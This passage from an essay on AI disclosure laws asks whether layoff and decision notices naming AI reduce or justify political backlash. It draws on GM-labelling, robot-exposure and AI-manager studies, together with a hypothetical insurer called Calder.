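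Researchers could separate the effect of naming the cause from the effect of financial help if a state gave every displaced worker the same help but named the cause for only some of them. Until then, they can't tell from the American experience how naming the cause alone affects the political reaction.

### Labels on genetically modified food

Opponents of disclosure sometimes worry that people will read an official label as a warning and fear a technology that does them no harm. Food companies made this argument against labels on genetically modified food. Vermont began requiring such labels in July 2016, and within weeks Congress overrode its law with a national one.

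In a 2018 article, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared attitudes toward genetically modified food in Vermont and the rest of the country before and after labels for it appeared in Vermont. They found that opposition fell by 19 percent in Vermont relative to elsewhere. The labels may have made the technology seem less threatening by giving shoppers a sense of control. Vermont is a single small state, though, and something else could have changed opinion there at the same time.

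Layoff notices that name AI may not calm people as the food labels did. Workers can't decline a layoff the way shoppers can put back food whose label they dislike. People who saw the labels also kept eating the food without falling ill, so each label gave them a little more reason to relax. A layoff notice appears only when people are losing their jobs, so readers who see more of them have more reason to worry.

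The comparison fits interaction notices much better. A customer who is told that a voice assistant is answering, and that she can press a key to reach a person, has roughly the same choice as the shopper. If the assistant solves her problem, she may come to object to it less. But Kolodinsky and Lusk measured attitudes to a technology, not to a government or party, so their result is weak evidence about political backlash.

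### Whether less anger is the right goal

Less backlash is the wrong test of the fifth premise, which says that disclosure "improves" the political response. Suppose that three former Calder employees learn that the claims system replaced them. One stops blaming immigrants and starts campaigning for retraining. Another becomes angry at Calder, which she had thought was struggling, and joins a protest outside its office. The third decides that no politician can stop software, and stops voting. A test based on backlash would wrongly count the third employee's response as a success and the second's as a failure.

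The third employee is plausible. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that voter turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in American counties more exposed to industrial robots, but not in those more exposed to import competition, although both kinds of exposure reduced incomes by similar amounts. In a survey experiment, they traced the difference to beliefs about whether government intervention works. Someone who switches from blaming trade to blaming automation might therefore become less angry only because she expects less from politics.

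The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in *The Aptness of Anger* that anger can be a fitting response to injustice even when it achieves nothing, and that asking victims to suppress fitting anger can wrong them a second time. On this view, a government shouldn't judge a disclosure law by how calm it keeps people. The law has worked if learning the true cause makes people angrier and their anger fits what happened.

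Less anger can also mean that people who deserve criticism escape it. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), workers under a human manager judged fairness largely by whether their rating matched their own view of their skill. This mattered much less under one AI manager, perhaps because people see an algorithm as more objective and don't suspect it of bad intentions. The paper warns that AI's capacity to "neutralize outrage" while cutting wages threatens accountability.

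Calder's employee might likewise object less to ranking 290th if a program ranked her than if her manager did, even though the program counted her medical leave against her. A decision notice could then protect Calder from complaints it deserves. But the experiment lasted only about 40 minutes, and it doesn't show that people accept whatever software decides, because workers felt less fairly treated by a second AI manager that gave even lower ratings and pay. Workers' sense of fairness also again depended on their ratings when a person delivered the AI's recommendations, which is how Calder's managers used the ranking.

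There are still good reasons to want less of some kinds of backlash. Immigrants who had nothing to do with a layoff shouldn't suffer for it, and a leader who ignores the law can harm people who never lost a job. Preventing these harms is a legitimate aim, though a narrower one than reducing anger in general. It would be good if a true statement about the cause helped, but the experiments give little reason to expect that naming AI will do much.

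A government that adopts disclosure to calm voters will be tempted to abandon it if the notices upset them. The senators behind the Clarity Act avoid this problem by arguing for accurate information, because that argument doesn't depend on how people react. Anyone who accepts it has to tolerate that voters who know why the jobs disappeared may demand tariffs, a tax on robots or a ban on claims software, even if those policies might be economic mistakes.

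Knowing that AI caused the layoffs isn't enough to tell whether anger at Calder would be justified. Losing a job is a harm, but not always an injustice. Most people in Ladreit's experiment thought firms owe help to the workers they lay off, but many didn't object to automation itself. By that standard, an insurer that automates its claims department, retrains most of the 120 handlers and pays the rest generously has done little wrong. One that gives them only the legal minimum and a link to a chatbot has done worse. Both would send the same notice under California's law, because it covers what the software will do and not how the firm treats the people it replaces.
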